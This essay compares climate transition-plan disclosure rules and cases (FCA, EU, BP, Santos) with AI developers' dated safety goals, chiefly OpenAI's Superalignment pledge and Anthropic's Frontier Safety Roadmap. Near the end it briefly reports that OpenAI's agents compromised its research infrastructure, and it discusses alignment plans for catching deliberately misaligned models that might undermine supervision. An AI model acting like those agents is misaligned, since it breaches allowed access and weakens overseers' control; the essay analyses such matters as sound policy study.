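The FCA published its final rules on 30 September 2026 and dropped mandatory disclosure. *PS26/19* (FCA, 2026) applies "comply or explain" to all the new standards, so a company either makes a disclosure or says why it has not. The rules take effect for accounting periods starting on or after 1 January 2027, and the first reports will appear in 2028.

Under the FCA's *UK Listing Rules (Sustainability Reporting Standards Disclosure) Instrument 2026* (2026), a company that leaves out climate disclosures must provide:

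- a summary of the requirements it has not met
- its reasons
- any steps it is taking, or plans to take, to make the disclosures in future

The earlier TCFD-based rule also required the company to say when it expected to make the missing disclosures. The new rule does not, although CGI had asked for explanations that were "clear, specific and time-bound". A company can now write that it is improving its data systems and repeat the sentence the next year without missing a deadline. The FCA could still encourage companies to be more specific through the technical note it is preparing on how to use comply or explain.

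The final instrument also adds the term "climate-related transition plan" to the listing rules and requires companies to state whether they have published one. A British listed company can still tell investors very little, either by not having a plan or by leaving out its plan's assumptions and explaining the omission. Investors will at least learn which companies have published plans, which makes it easier to put pressure on the rest.

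The FCA argued for comply or explain on the grounds that climate risks affect companies differently. *FCA drops plan for mandatory climate risk reporting by listed firms* (Ingham, 2026) quotes the FCA as saying this approach would let companies concentrate on useful information instead of applying the standards "mechanically" and producing long disclosures of little value. The FCA also expected investors to demand disclosures from the companies where climate matters most.

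IFRS S2 already limits disclosure to material information, so a software company with few climate risks would not have had to write pages about them under a mandatory rule. This weakens the point about mechanical reporting. The company would still have had to assess those risks and decide what was material, which costs money. Some respondents told the FCA that the burden on small companies could be disproportionate.

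Two panels that advise the FCA on listing and markets, LAAP and MPP (2026), warned that a mandatory rule would widen the gap between British requirements and those in the US, London's main rival for listings. They also compared such a rule unfavourably with the EU's rules, which depend on a company's size. *UK regulator abandons mandatory climate disclosures for listed companies* (Seers, 2026) noted that the Trump administration had abandoned plans for any American climate disclosure rule.

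A country that required AI safety plans would face the same argument, which is stronger when companies can leave easily. A business that dislikes London's listing rules can list its shares in New York and keep selling to British customers. But if an AI rule applied to every developer offering its models in a country, a developer would have to give up that market to avoid it.

The panels also saw too little evidence that the benefits of a mandatory rule would outweigh its costs, particularly for small and medium-sized companies. But most members of the IRSG (2026), a financial industry group in the City of London, supported mandatory climate disclosures as long as companies had enough time to prepare.

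The FCA drew opposite conclusions from similar evidence in January and September. In January it said a mandatory rule was appropriate because companies had steadily improved their reporting under comply or explain. In September it cited high levels of disclosure under comply or explain as a reason to keep that system. Seers reported that 92% of the FTSE 350 annual reports the FCA reviewed for 2025 complied with the TCFD recommendations.

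That figure is good evidence that large companies will disclose a lot under comply or explain, at least when investors expect it. It is weaker evidence about transition plans, because the FCA's older guidance referred companies to the TCFD's recommendations on disclosing plans but did not set out what a plan should cover, so a company could comply with the old rules without giving the detail about assumptions that IFRS S2 requires.

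AI developers could also ignore a comply-or-explain rule more easily. Shareholders in a large British company can compare its report with hundreds of others and vote against directors who give poor explanations. There are only a few frontier developers, and some have founders or parent companies that outside shareholders can't easily overrule. If several gave the same weak explanation, it could become standard.

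### What the EU removed

The EU had gone further than the UK by passing a law that came much closer to a duty to act than anything in IFRS S2. Its 2024 due diligence directive would have required large companies to adopt a transition plan compatible with the 1.5°C goal and make their best efforts to carry it out. The plan would have had to include targets for 2030 and for every five years up to 2050, and companies would have had to update it every year and describe their progress.

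In February 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to simplify corporate reporting. Companies would still have to adopt transition plans, but would no longer have a separate duty to carry them out. In December 2025 the European Parliament and the member states went further and agreed to delete the transition plan duty from the directive. Seers placed the FCA's decision alongside this wider European retreat.

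The EU kept its separate reporting directive, but the same deal limited it to companies with more than 1,000 employees and over €450 million in turnover. Companies still in scope have to report on their transition plans, but the due diligence directive no longer requires them to adopt one. The EU's rules are therefore now close to IFRS S2, in that they require disclosure about plans that companies choose to make. The EU's original 2023 reporting standards were more demanding than the FCA's new rule in one respect, because they required a company without a transition plan to say whether it would adopt one and, if so, when.

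## What became of dated climate plans: BP, Santos and the targets due in 2020

British and EU rules now largely leave companies to decide whether to have a transition plan, but many companies set targets with deadlines anyway. Jones (2026) found in *Emission Impossible* that 84% of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, disclosed a climate target in 2025, and warned that many targets were at risk. Many of these targets run to 2030 or later, so the best evidence on what happens when targets come due is from an older group that ended in 2020.

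### Targets that ended in 2020

Shirley Lu of Harvard Business School and two co-authors followed 1,041 companies with emissions targets for 2020, using data from CDP, a nonprofit that collects environmental information from companies. They published their results as *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* in the journal *Nature Climate Change* in January 2025.

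The researchers found that 320 companies (31%) had targets that "disappeared", meaning that the company stopped reporting its progress or moved the goal to a later date (Columbia News Service, *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability*, 2025). Another 88 (8%) disclosed that they had missed their targets, and the remaining 633 (61%) reported success.

Only about 12% of the companies that reported an outcome had missed their targets. The researchers also checked some of the disappeared targets, those of 117 companies that had promised an absolute cut in emissions, and found that 63% would have missed them. If the same rate held for all 320 companies whose targets disappeared, about 290 of the 1,041 companies missed, more than three times the number that admitted it. This estimate is rough because the 117 may not be typical of the rest. But a company that stopped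 reporting on its target was much more likely to have missed it than one that reported a result.

The success figure also warrants some caution because companies supplied their own data and pandemic lockdowns reduced many businesses' emissions in 2020. Richard Heede, director of the Climate Accountability Institute, described such commitments as "often modest". Fewer companies might have met demanding targets in an ordinary year.

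In 2017, the airline Finnair announced that by 2020 it would cut the intensity of its carbon emissions by about 17% from 2013 levels. Its financial statements in 2020 did not mention that target. Finnair had set two new ones, to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and to reach net zero by 2045, so someone who read only the latest documents would have seen a company becoming more ambitious.

Missed targets drew little attention. The researchers searched two business news databases for the 88 companies that had disclosed a missed target and found coverage of three. *Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets*, a summary of an earlier version of the work published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, reports no significant reaction in share prices or trading volumes. These companies also saw no significant adverse change in media sentiment, environmental scores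 or shareholder proposals.

The researchers suggest that a lack of public awareness could explain investors' weak response to the failures, and the near absence of news coverage supports this. But share prices would look the same if investors had read about a missed target and decided that it cost the company nothing. More disclosure would help only if investors hadn't known. If they knew and didn't care, someone would have to attach a financial cost to failure. Stefan Reichelstein, an emeritus professor of accounting at Stanford, told Columbia News Service that a carbon price would do this, because companies would pay for the emissions they had failed to cut.

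NewClimate Institute's *To make progress on climate we need to hold companies to account* argues that the current system rewards ambition over action. If so, a company can benefit when it announces a target and lose very little if it later misses it.

IFRS S2 addresses the disappearing targets by requiring companies that apply it in full to report performance against each target and explain any revisions. Without such a rule, outsiders have trouble checking what happened to a target. Under its data agreement with CDP, Lu's team could not name the companies whose targets had disappeared. CDP has also removed a search function that gave the public access to a small number of company responses.

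### Whether disclosure duties change behaviour

Companies pursued their 2020 targets under weak reporting rules, so the results don't show whether a stronger duty would have led more of them to meet their targets. Finding that out requires comparing companies that have the duty with companies that don't.

In 2013 the UK began requiring British-incorporated listed companies to state their greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports. *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar, Ernstberger, Reichelstein and colleagues, 2021) compared these companies with other European companies before and after the change. The British companies cut their emissions by about 8% relative to the others, with no significant change in their gross margins.

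Both groups had plants in the EU's emissions trading system, which already published emissions for each site. The new duty therefore gave investors a company total in a document they were likely to read, rather than entirely new data. It is encouraging that such a small change could have a measurable effect.

The comparison is better evidence of cause than a before-and-after figure, because it removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as the EU carbon price. It doesn't automatically remove events that affected only Britain. In April 2013 the UK also introduced an extra tax on fossil fuels burned in power stations, which gave generators a reason to cut emissions whether or not they disclosed anything. The 8% estimate depends on how well the study separated the effect of disclosure from the effect of the tax.

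The British rule also covered past emissions, and a duty to publish a plan might work differently. A company can improve its reported emissions only by cutting them or changing how it counts them, but it can make a plan easier to meet by promising less. The study supports requiring AI developers to report results, such as how often their monitors fail, more strongly than requiring them to publish forecasts.

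### BP's 2030 production target

BP's plan to produce less oil and gas received far more attention than the typical corporate target, but the company still abandoned it within five years.

BP announced the plan on 4 August 2020. It expected production to fall by at least 1 million barrels of oil equivalent a day, or 40%, to 1.5 million in 2030, according to S&P Global (2020). In *Bernard's note to staff*, chief executive Bernard Looney wrote that BP would "no longer be predominantly a hydrocarbon company", though he expected oil and gas to remain its main source of earnings for several years. The campaign group Oil Change International (2020) pointed out that the target left out BP's large stake in the Russian oil company Rosneft.

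Production is easier to check than most emissions figures, since oil companies measure and report it routinely. But BP could still meet a production target by selling oil fields to other producers, a practice called "paper decarbonisation".

BP made its first revision in February 2023, reducing the planned cut to 25%, which meant producing about 2 million barrels a day in 2030. Russia's invasion of Ukraine had pushed up energy prices, and BP said publicly that the world needed secure and affordable energy as well as lower-carbon energy. But Energy Live News later reported that BP was under pressure from investors who cared more about short-term profits than long-term sustainability, and gave this as the reason for the change.

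By October 2024, the same outlet was reporting that under its next chief executive, Murray Auchincloss, BP had dropped its goal of cutting production. On 26 February 2025, BP published a new target of 2.3 to 2.5 million barrels a day in 2030. Argus Media's *BP raises oil and gas output goal in strategy reset* (2025) noted that this left little room for growth, because BP had produced 2.36 million in 2024. But the new target was at least 50% higher than the 2030 output BP had planned in 2020.

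BP cut its planned spending on renewable energy businesses by more than $5 billion a year and raised oil and gas spending to $10 billion. Reuters' *BP cuts renewable investment and boosts oil and gas in strategy shift* (2025) said the aim was to improve earnings and investor confidence after BP had performed worse than Shell and Exxon. A fuller copy of the story, published by Business Recorder under the same title, quotes Auchincloss calling the change "a radical shift". In BP's statement, he promised an "unwavering focus on growing long-term shareholder value".

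Readers could have seen signs of trouble before the 2025 announcement. If BP had cut production evenly from 2.5 million barrels a day in 2020 to 1.5 million in 2030, it would have produced 2.1 million in 2024, well below its actual output that year. BP had not promised to cut at an even pace, so the gap didn't prove that it would miss the original target, but it gave investors good reason to ask how BP expected to catch up.

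Investors reacted in opposite ways. BP had not asked them to vote on its 2023 retreat, and at the next annual meeting five UK pension schemes voted against re-electing the chairman, Helge Lund. Morningstar's *BP AGM chair re-elected, climate resolution fails* reports that Lund kept his post and that a resolution to align BP's 2030 Scope 3 targets with the Paris Agreement was defeated. Elliott Investment Management, an activist investor, then built a 5% stake in BP and pressed it to change strategy. City AM's *BP suffers shareholder revolt over climate U-turn at crunch AGM* says Elliott wanted BP to concentrate on its core oil and gas business.

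BP's shares were down 1.7% on the afternoon of the 2025 announcement, according to GPS Daily's *BP ditches climate targets in pivot back to oil and gas*. Some investors may have disliked the loss of the climate target, while others may have wanted BP to go further. BP also announced asset sales and new spending plans that day, so the fall is very weak evidence of how investors viewed the loss of the target.

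Shareholders were firmer on disclosure. In April 2026 BP asked them to cancel two climate reporting requirements that earlier shareholder votes had imposed. BP argued that mandatory disclosure rules had "largely superseded" them, according to AJ Bell's *BP shareholders reject management bid to cut climate impact reporting*. The proposal failed, with about 47% support (Quartz, 2026) when BP needed 75%. The FCA weakened BP's argument five months later by choosing comply or explain for its new climate disclosures.

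At the same meeting, the new chairman, Albert Manifold, received just under 82% support. Directors usually get close to 100% (Ferman, 2026, *bp shareholders reject key proposals amid pressure to boost upstream focus*). Legal & General, a large shareholder, opposed Manifold partly because it thought he was making BP less transparent. BP had also excluded a resolution asking how it would protect shareholder value if demand for oil and gas fell (Financial Times, *BP suffers heavy defeat in investor climate vote*). But a proposal to allow online-only meetings failed by about the same margin as the disclosure proposal, so some of the opposition may have been about how BP's leadership treated shareholders in general.

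Disclosure let everyone see how far BP had retreated and gave unhappy shareholders specific figures to object to, but it did not make BP keep the target. The shareholders could replace the board, and an influential group of them wanted more oil and gas. The published target also helped that group by showing them exactly which policy to oppose.

Frontier developers probably resemble BP more than the typical company in Lu's sample. There are only a few of them, and journalists, researchers and competitors read what they publish, so a major safety goal is less likely to disappear unnoticed. The greater risk is that a developer openly weakens the goal when it becomes expensive and gives a plausible reason. Sometimes the reason will be good. The war in Ukraine did change energy markets, and a company that never revised its plan would be ignoring new evidence. Readers could judge a revision more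 easily if the developer had said in the original plan what kind of event would justify one.

### The claim against Santos

Santos, an Australian oil and gas producer, kept its targets but was sued over the assumptions behind them. The Australasian Centre for Corporate Responsibility (ACCR), a shareholder advocacy group that owned Santos shares, filed the case in August 2021. A&O Shearman's *Federal Court of Australia dismisses landmark greenwashing case against Santos* calls it the first case internationally to challenge the truth of a company's statements about its net-zero targets.

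Santos had told investors that it had a "clear and credible" plan to cut its Scope 1 and 2 emissions by 26–30% by 2030 and reach net zero by 2040. The ACCR said the company had not disclosed the assumptions behind those targets. Turnbull, Button and colleagues (2026) report in *ACCR v Santos* that the ACCR alleged Santos had excluded emissions from future oil and gas exploration and from producing "blue" hydrogen, which is made from natural gas while the carbon dioxide is captured and stored. The plan also relied on expanding carbon capture in ways the ACCR considered speculative.

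The ACCR also objected to Santos's descriptions of natural gas as a "clean fuel" and its planned hydrogen as "zero emissions". It asked the court to declare that Santos had broken the law and to issue an injunction, but did not seek damages.

Under the Australian laws in the case, a statement about the future counts as misleading unless the company had reasonable grounds for making it. This rule is useful for judging plans because nobody can prove in 2020 that a 2040 target is false, but a court can examine what the company knew and what work it had done when it made the promise.

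Santos replied that its targets reflected its view of opportunities in an industry where technology, markets and regulation change quickly. It said any reasonable investor would have understood this.

Justice Markovic dismissed every claim on 17 February 2026 and ordered the ACCR to pay Santos's costs. She found that the statements were meant for a broad group of investors who were interested in climate change but were not assumed to have scientific training, and who expected Santos to change its route to the targets as circumstances changed. In her view, those investors would have known that the targets depended on developments outside Santos's control.

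She also found that Santos had reasonable grounds. She accepted expert evidence that long-range targets don't have to rest only on "existing, objective or verifiable facts". Santos had spent years studying a possible hydrogen market and had described activities such as the carbon capture expansion as planned and conditional. The court rejected the complaints about wording because investors would have read "clean" as a comparison with coal and diesel, and "zero emissions" hydrogen as hydrogen with no *net* emissions.

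The omissions did not change the result. HFW's *It ain't easy proving greenwashing* explains that reasonable grounds did not require the completeness or precision the ACCR demanded, and that Santos had presented its roadmap as subject to change. The judge added that a reasonable reader would not think Santos had "undertaken detailed economic or market analysis" of a range of future scenarios.

That finding is discouraging for anyone who hopes transition plans will inform investors, because a company can leave out a lot without misleading readers who expect very little analysis behind a plan. ACCR co-chief executive Brynn O'Brien said the judgment set the bar "well below market and investor expectations" and left investors to investigate the assumptions for themselves. ACCR appealed on 17 March 2026.

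But companies can't treat the ruling as permission to say anything. Riona Moodley, a climate litigation researcher quoted in UNSW's *Santos case ruling is not green light for greenwashing* (2026), stressed that the outcome depended on the evidence Santos could produce. Santos could show years of internal planning, expert advice and board-level attention. A company that had picked a date for a press release would have had a much harder time defending itself. *Santos successfully defends ACCR greenwashing allegations* (Bednall, 2026) also describes the ruling as a decision on the facts.

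Investors had to wait for a lawsuit to see much of that evidence. Santos presented its roadmap in December 2020, and the judgment came more than five years later, when over half the time before the 2030 target had passed.

Australia's newer disclosure rules should make companies disclose some of this information earlier. Since January 2025, Australia has been phasing in mandatory climate reports under a local version of IFRS S2. These reports must include the key assumptions and dependencies behind a transition plan. Santos made its statements before those rules existed. Turnbull and colleagues say it is not yet clear whether courts will be as flexible about mandatory disclosures as Justice Markovic was about voluntary ones.

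### Liability and what companies choose to publish

The Santos case shows a difficulty in making companies legally liable for their plans. Without liability, they can promise things they don't intend to do, but too much liability makes it safest for them to publish a vague plan or none at all.

The case for liability is that it gives companies a reason to check whether they can meet a target before they announce it. Although Santos won, the law firm A&O Shearman responded to the ruling by advising companies to state their assumptions precisely and keep evidence that they had considered whether their targets were achievable, which could improve their plans.

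Australian courts have also imposed large penalties for greenwashing, ordering the pension provider Mercer to pay A$11.3 million and the fund manager Vanguard to pay A$12.9 million. Mercer had marketed some investment options as excluding fossil fuel companies when its policies allowed investments in them. Vanguard had claimed to screen a fund against ethical criteria, but its screening had significant gaps. These cases concerned existing policies and practices, so the regulator did not have to prove that a forecast was unreasonable. Liability probably does more to stop false claims about current practices than to stop weak promises about future ones.

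The opposing argument is that detailed plans create more material for lawsuits. A company that publishes a hydrogen price forecast can face questions in court that a competitor without a published forecast avoids. The Santos ruling could also encourage companies to add more conditions and disclaimers, since the judge relied partly on the uncertainty Santos had expressed. This might make plans longer while committing companies to less.

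In June 2024 Canada's parliament passed a law requiring companies to substantiate claims about the environmental benefits of their business activities using internationally recognised methods. The Pathways Alliance, a group of large oil sands companies, removed its website content and blamed uncertainty about the new law. The law may have worked as it should, by discouraging claims that companies can't support, but a company afraid of lawsuits might also remove accurate figures that are expensive to defend. We can't tell from the removal alone how much of the content was unsupported and how much was accurate.

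Legal costs also deter those best placed to sue. The ACCR must pay Santos's costs unless it wins on appeal. In a separate case, a court ordered the Environmental Defenders Office, a public interest law firm, to pay Santos just over A$9 million. Few campaign groups can take that risk often, so companies may face less legal pressure than the wording of the law suggests.

Australia has tried to reduce companies' incentive to stay quiet by temporarily limiting liability. In the first years of mandatory reporting, private litigants generally cannot sue over statements about transition plans in a company's sustainability report, though the regulator can still act. Turnbull and colleagues say ordinary liability returns for financial years starting after 31 December 2027. The temporary protection gives companies time to learn how to write the reports, but some may publish less when it ends.

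The UK gives companies more lasting protection. Under the Companies Act 2006, directors are liable to their company for a false statement in its strategic or directors' report only if they knew it was untrue or were reckless about whether it was true. They are liable for an omission only if they knew they were dishonestly concealing a material fact. Under a separate law, investors who sue a listed company over its published information generally have to prove the same things about its senior managers. Since January 2026, a similar test of knowledge or recklessness has applied to certain forward-looking statements in prospectuses, the documents companies publish when offering securities to the public.

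These tests are much harder for a claimant to meet than the one in the Santos case. In Australia, a company can lose because it had no reasonable grounds for a target, even if its managers sincerely believed in it. A British investor complaining about unstated assumptions would usually have to show that managers had dishonestly hidden them. Legal risk is therefore a weak excuse for British companies to leave a plan's assumptions out of their annual reports.

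But the directors' protection covers only certain reports. A company that follows the Transition Plan Taskforce's advice to publish a standalone plan may lose that protection for anything it says only there. This could lead companies to publish less detail, or to move the detail into the annual report, where fewer people outside finance will read it.

A disclosure duty and protection for honest mistakes work better together than either does alone. Protection alone still lets a company stay silent, while a duty alone gives it a reason to make each assumption too vague to be wrong. Suppose the invented steelmaker has to publish its forecast that hydrogen will cost $2 a kilogram by 2029, and the price turns out to be $5. Under a British-style rule, it should not face liability if its managers believed the forecast and had not been reckless. The legal risk should be much greater if their internal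 estimate had been $5 all along.

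## OpenAI's 2023 Superalignment goal

In July 2023 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, gave itself four years to solve a scientific problem that nobody knew how to solve. This target was much harder to measure than BP's promise to cut production by a number of barrels. OpenAI's target was the first prominent one for safety research that a frontier developer had set with a deadline, and OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for it ten months later.

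### The July 2023 announcement

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) addresses how to make superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, "follow human intent", a problem researchers call alignment. OpenAI believed superintelligence could arrive within the decade. Developers already had methods for aligning weaker models, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and training steers the model towards the ones they prefer. But these methods work only if people can tell good answers from bad ones, and OpenAI expected the methods to fail once models became much smarter than their supervisors.

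OpenAI's goal was "to solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years", or by July 2027. It pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute is the computing power that AI developers use to train and run models. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, would lead a new team.

They planned to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then use vast amounts of compute to have it work on aligning more capable systems. Aligning this first automated researcher would take three steps:

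1. Develop a training method that still works when people can't judge the results. AI systems would help with the judging, and the team would study how models apply what they learn from supervised tasks to unsupervised ones.
2. Validate the trained model by automatically searching for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble in its internal workings.
3. Test the whole process by deliberately training misaligned models and checking that the team's techniques caught the worst problems.

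OpenAI called the goal "incredibly ambitious" and did not guarantee success. It expected its research priorities to change and planned to share more of its roadmap later.

### The team's work and its dissolution

In December 2023, the team published a paper on getting a less powerful AI model to control a more powerful one. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, described the experiments as successful. The weaker model stands in for people supervising a superintelligence, so the work was relevant to the training method OpenAI needed, though it was still a long way from an automated researcher.

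By then the team had effectively lost one of its leaders. Sutskever sat on the OpenAI board that fired chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023. Altman returned after the staff rebelled, and Sutskever left the board. People familiar with the team's work told Kahn that Sutskever played no part in directing it after that.

Sutskever and Leike announced their resignations on 14 May 2024, according to Fortune (2024). Three days later, Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. Quartz reported that, according to OpenAI, its other research efforts would absorb the work.

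Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike and set out their own approach to safety. Kahn understood it to mean much more testing of models in development and less theoretical work on future ones. This differed from the strategy OpenAI had announced in 2023, though there is a reasonable case for it, since researchers can run experiments on a model that exists. A company applying IFRS S2 would have had to explain any resulting change to its target.

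Later that month OpenAI formed a Safety and Security Committee, led by Altman, to advise on critical safety decisions. Fortune (2024) described it as a new team with the old team's responsibilities. More researchers left over the summer. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had quit OpenAI in April, told Fortune (2024) in August that nearly half of the staff working on long-term risks had left.

### Whether OpenAI provided the compute

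Six people familiar with the team told Kahn it never received anything close to the promised 20%. The team got a share of OpenAI's ordinary compute budget, which the company reassessed every quarter, and executives routinely turned down its requests for more between budget rounds. Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after the boardroom dispute. One said it had existed from the start.

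In April 2026, the blogger Zvi's *OpenAI #16* quoted a *New Yorker* article in which four people who worked on or closely with the team put its actual share at 1–2% of the company's compute. Tech Brew also reported that figure. A researcher on the team said most of that compute was on OpenAI's oldest cluster, which had the worst chips. The researchers believed OpenAI was keeping better hardware for profitable work, which OpenAI disputes. When Leike complained to Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, she reportedly told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic.

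The 1–2% figure isn't directly comparable with the 20% pledge, which covered only the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If that was 100,000 chips, the pledge might mean 20,000 chips in each of the four years, or 5,000 chips a year, adding up to 20% over the whole period. If OpenAI had meanwhile grown to 400,000 chips, 5,000 would be just over 1% of its compute, and the company would still be on schedule under the second reading.

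One of Kahn's sources said OpenAI never told the team which reading was right. The company could even have provided 1% or 2% for three years and most of the compute in the fourth, and nobody could have proved a breach until the final year. It seems unlikely that OpenAI intended this, since Murati's reported answer and the repeated refusals would be odd if the company had been planning a large increase later.

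In July 2024, five U.S. senators asked Altman whether OpenAI would honour the pledge, what steps it was taking and, if it would not honour it, what percentage of its compute it was devoting to safety research (U.S. Senate, 2024). OpenAI replied that it would uphold its promise (NDTV, 2024), but its answer on the pledge gave no figure for the compute used so far. Altman then wrote that the 20% was for "safety efforts across the entire company".

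OpenAI had some basis for saying that the pledge extended beyond one team. In its 2023 announcement, it called the new team its "chief basic research bet" and said it expected many other teams to contribute. But the pledge was for superintelligence alignment, and OpenAI had described the team's work as additional to its existing safety work on current products. If compute spent on making ChatGPT safer also counted, OpenAI could meet the pledge with much less research on superintelligence. Altman presented this broader pledge as what OpenAI had said all along.

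### Four questions for the 2023 plan

A good transition plan should state what counts as success, what the interim milestones are, what the plan depends on and who reports progress. OpenAI partly explained what would count as success and what its plan depended on, but hardly addressed interim milestones or who would report progress.

In a footnote, OpenAI defined success as convincing other machine learning and safety researchers, with evidence and arguments, that the team had solved the problem. This was a useful check, because OpenAI could not simply declare success itself. But the footnote didn't specify whose agreement was needed or what evidence would be enough. If half the field were convinced in July 2027, OpenAI and its critics could both claim to be right. A more precise definition would have helped at the deadline, but it would have revealed little by May 2024, when nobody was claiming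 success.

The three research steps had no dates, so there were no milestones. OpenAI could easily have turned the third step into one by promising, for example, that by July 2024 the team would train ten models with hidden flaws and an independent group would find at least eight of them. The team closed in May, two months before that milestone would have come due, so its main use would have been to let outsiders ask OpenAI then who would run the test.

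OpenAI named compute and the recruitment of excellent researchers as dependencies. It also warned in a footnote that some technical assumptions might fail, including the assumption that models would be unable to detect and undermine supervision during training. It did not mention that executives had to keep approving the team's compute every quarter, which was the first condition to cause trouble. According to Kahn's sources, Sutskever was the only person on the team with enough influence to win arguments over compute. If OpenAI had listed executive approval as a dependency and said who was responsible for securing it, readers would have had reason to worry as soon as Sutskever stopped working with the team.

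Regular reporting would have made the biggest difference. OpenAI named two leaders but required no one to report on progress and set no reporting schedule. Since it already budgeted compute by the quarter, it could have published the team's share with little extra work. A first figure in October 2023 would have appeared seven months before Kahn's article. To produce it, OpenAI would also have had to decide early what the 20% meant.

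Instead, the public depended on people who took a personal risk by talking. Kahn's sources stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or the equity they had already earned. OpenAI had made departing employees sign agreements that let it take back that equity if they criticised the company. Altman said OpenAI had never enforced this and was changing its paperwork.

Earlier disclosure might not have saved the team, just as disclosure did not make BP keep its production target. But it would have helped the researchers OpenAI was trying to hire. The announcement was also a job advertisement, and Leike later told the *New Yorker* that the effort had been "a pretty effective retention tool". Someone deciding whether to join in early 2024 would have wanted to know that the team wasn't getting its compute.

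### The dates for automated AI research

OpenAI has been clearer about some of its capability goals. On a livestream in autumn 2025, Jakub Pachocki, Sutskever's successor as chief scientist, said the company expected to have AI that could do intern-level research by September 2026. The Information reported that more advanced AI research would follow by March 2028.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, reported that the company had met the intern goal and was making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI used "intern" to mean an AI that can do clearly specified research work under human direction, including work that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of AI agents' effort for every human workday. The agents still needed a lot of help, and people had intervened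 at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

These goals would do better than Superalignment on the four questions. They have an interim date and a rough definition of success, and OpenAI published figures when that date arrived. But it did not say what result would meet the intern goal, and Fortune (2026) pointed out that the company had used its own metrics to judge its success.

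Part of the difference arises because a developer can count the tasks an AI completes but has no comparable count for alignment. Pachocki (2026) notes in *An Alien Mind* that current training methods also improve easily measured abilities faster than others. The difficulty of measuring alignment doesn't excuse OpenAI's silence about compute, which it can measure in detail. *Research acceleration* reports that the computing chips assigned to Astra, OpenAI's newest class of models, fell by 59.2% in the week after OpenAI restricted work on it in August 2026.

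Neither *Research acceleration* nor *An Alien Mind* ties a dated safety milestone to March 2028. OpenAI relies on preconditions instead. It says it will slow or stop development if it can't sufficiently safeguard its systems, and in a policy document it also asks governments to set shared "safety bars" for when development should slow or stop. OpenAI acted on this approach in summer 2026, after its agents compromised its research infrastructure. It paused one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment while it improved security and monitoring.

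But a precondition on one model can shift work to other models without delaying much of it. When OpenAI restricted Astra in August, its researchers moved to other models, and this shift offset about 85% of the drop in the training work OpenAI analysed. A safety plan would need to specify whether a missed safety result delays work on a single model or all comparable research.

As of December 2026, the July 2027 date is seven months away, and neither September document mentions it. Pachocki writes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He also says the field has no satisfactory theory of how models generalise from their training to new situations, and is unlikely to develop one soon without more powerful AI. Generalisation was part of the first step in the 2023 plan, so OpenAI looks very likely to miss the original goal.

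OpenAI's 2023 plan needed an automated alignment researcher early enough to finish its work by July 2027. OpenAI now says that an automated AI researcher could also work on alignment, but it expects to have one by March 2028, eight months after that deadline. OpenAI might build the researcher early or solve alignment another way, but if it had kept updating the Superalignment plan, it would have had to explain how the two dates fit together.

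### Dated goals at other developers

Anthropic has published a list of dated safety goals. It is less clear whether Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have set any. All three have published safety frameworks, but METR did not find a schedule of safety research among the common elements of such documents. One of the companies could still have set a dated goal elsewhere. Google, Meta and SpaceX, which owns xAI, have promised the White House roadmaps by the end of December 2026. These may add dated safety goals if they cover research as well as existing controls.

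## Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap

The Frontier Safety Roadmap from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is the nearest thing in AI to a climate transition plan. It started in February 2026 with eight safety goals, each with a target date, and the company keeps a public log of their status. By 19 October, Anthropic had completed four goals and retired one, leaving three open. The retired goal was the only one in the roadmap's alignment category.

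The log is a far better record than the one OpenAI left of its Superalignment work. But Anthropic introduced the roadmap in the same document in which it dropped an implied promise to stop building more powerful models if its safeguards weren't ready. Some critics thought the new goals were a poor substitute.

### The promise Anthropic dropped

Anthropic calls its safety framework the Responsible Scaling Policy and published the first version in September 2023. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still contained a public promise that the company would neither build nor release a model that could cause a catastrophe until it had safeguards that kept the risks acceptable.

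Anthropic grouped the safeguards into numbered "AI Safety Levels". The third, ASL-3, includes filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, and security measures against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Anthropic activated these protections in May 2025. It left the fourth level mostly undefined, though people generally took it to mean protection against government-backed hackers.

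The promise had an exception, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, traces how it grew. At first, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" involving a reckless rival. From the policy's second version on, it could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protections. The promise was always conditional in principle, but many readers took it as binding, and Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for not correcting them.

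Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and removed the language about keeping risks acceptable. Anthropic now lists what it will do regardless of its competitors separately from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It kept ASL-3 on the first list and put protection against theft by governments on the second, which it says it can't commit to following alone. The policy replaced the old promise with Risk Reports and the roadmap, whose contents are "not hard commitments but rather public goals".

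### Anthropic's reasons

The main reason was a collective-action problem. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused to build safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The developer that paused would also lose its ability to do useful safety research, and the world could end up less safe.

Companies make a similar argument about climate. If one steelmaker shuts its coal furnaces and a competitor takes its orders, total emissions may hardly change. The argument depends on correctly predicting that the competitor will take the orders, and Anthropic conceded that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen". Anthropic's argument also assumes that the world is safer with Anthropic at the frontier than without it. Anthropic has an interest in believing this, though it may still be true.

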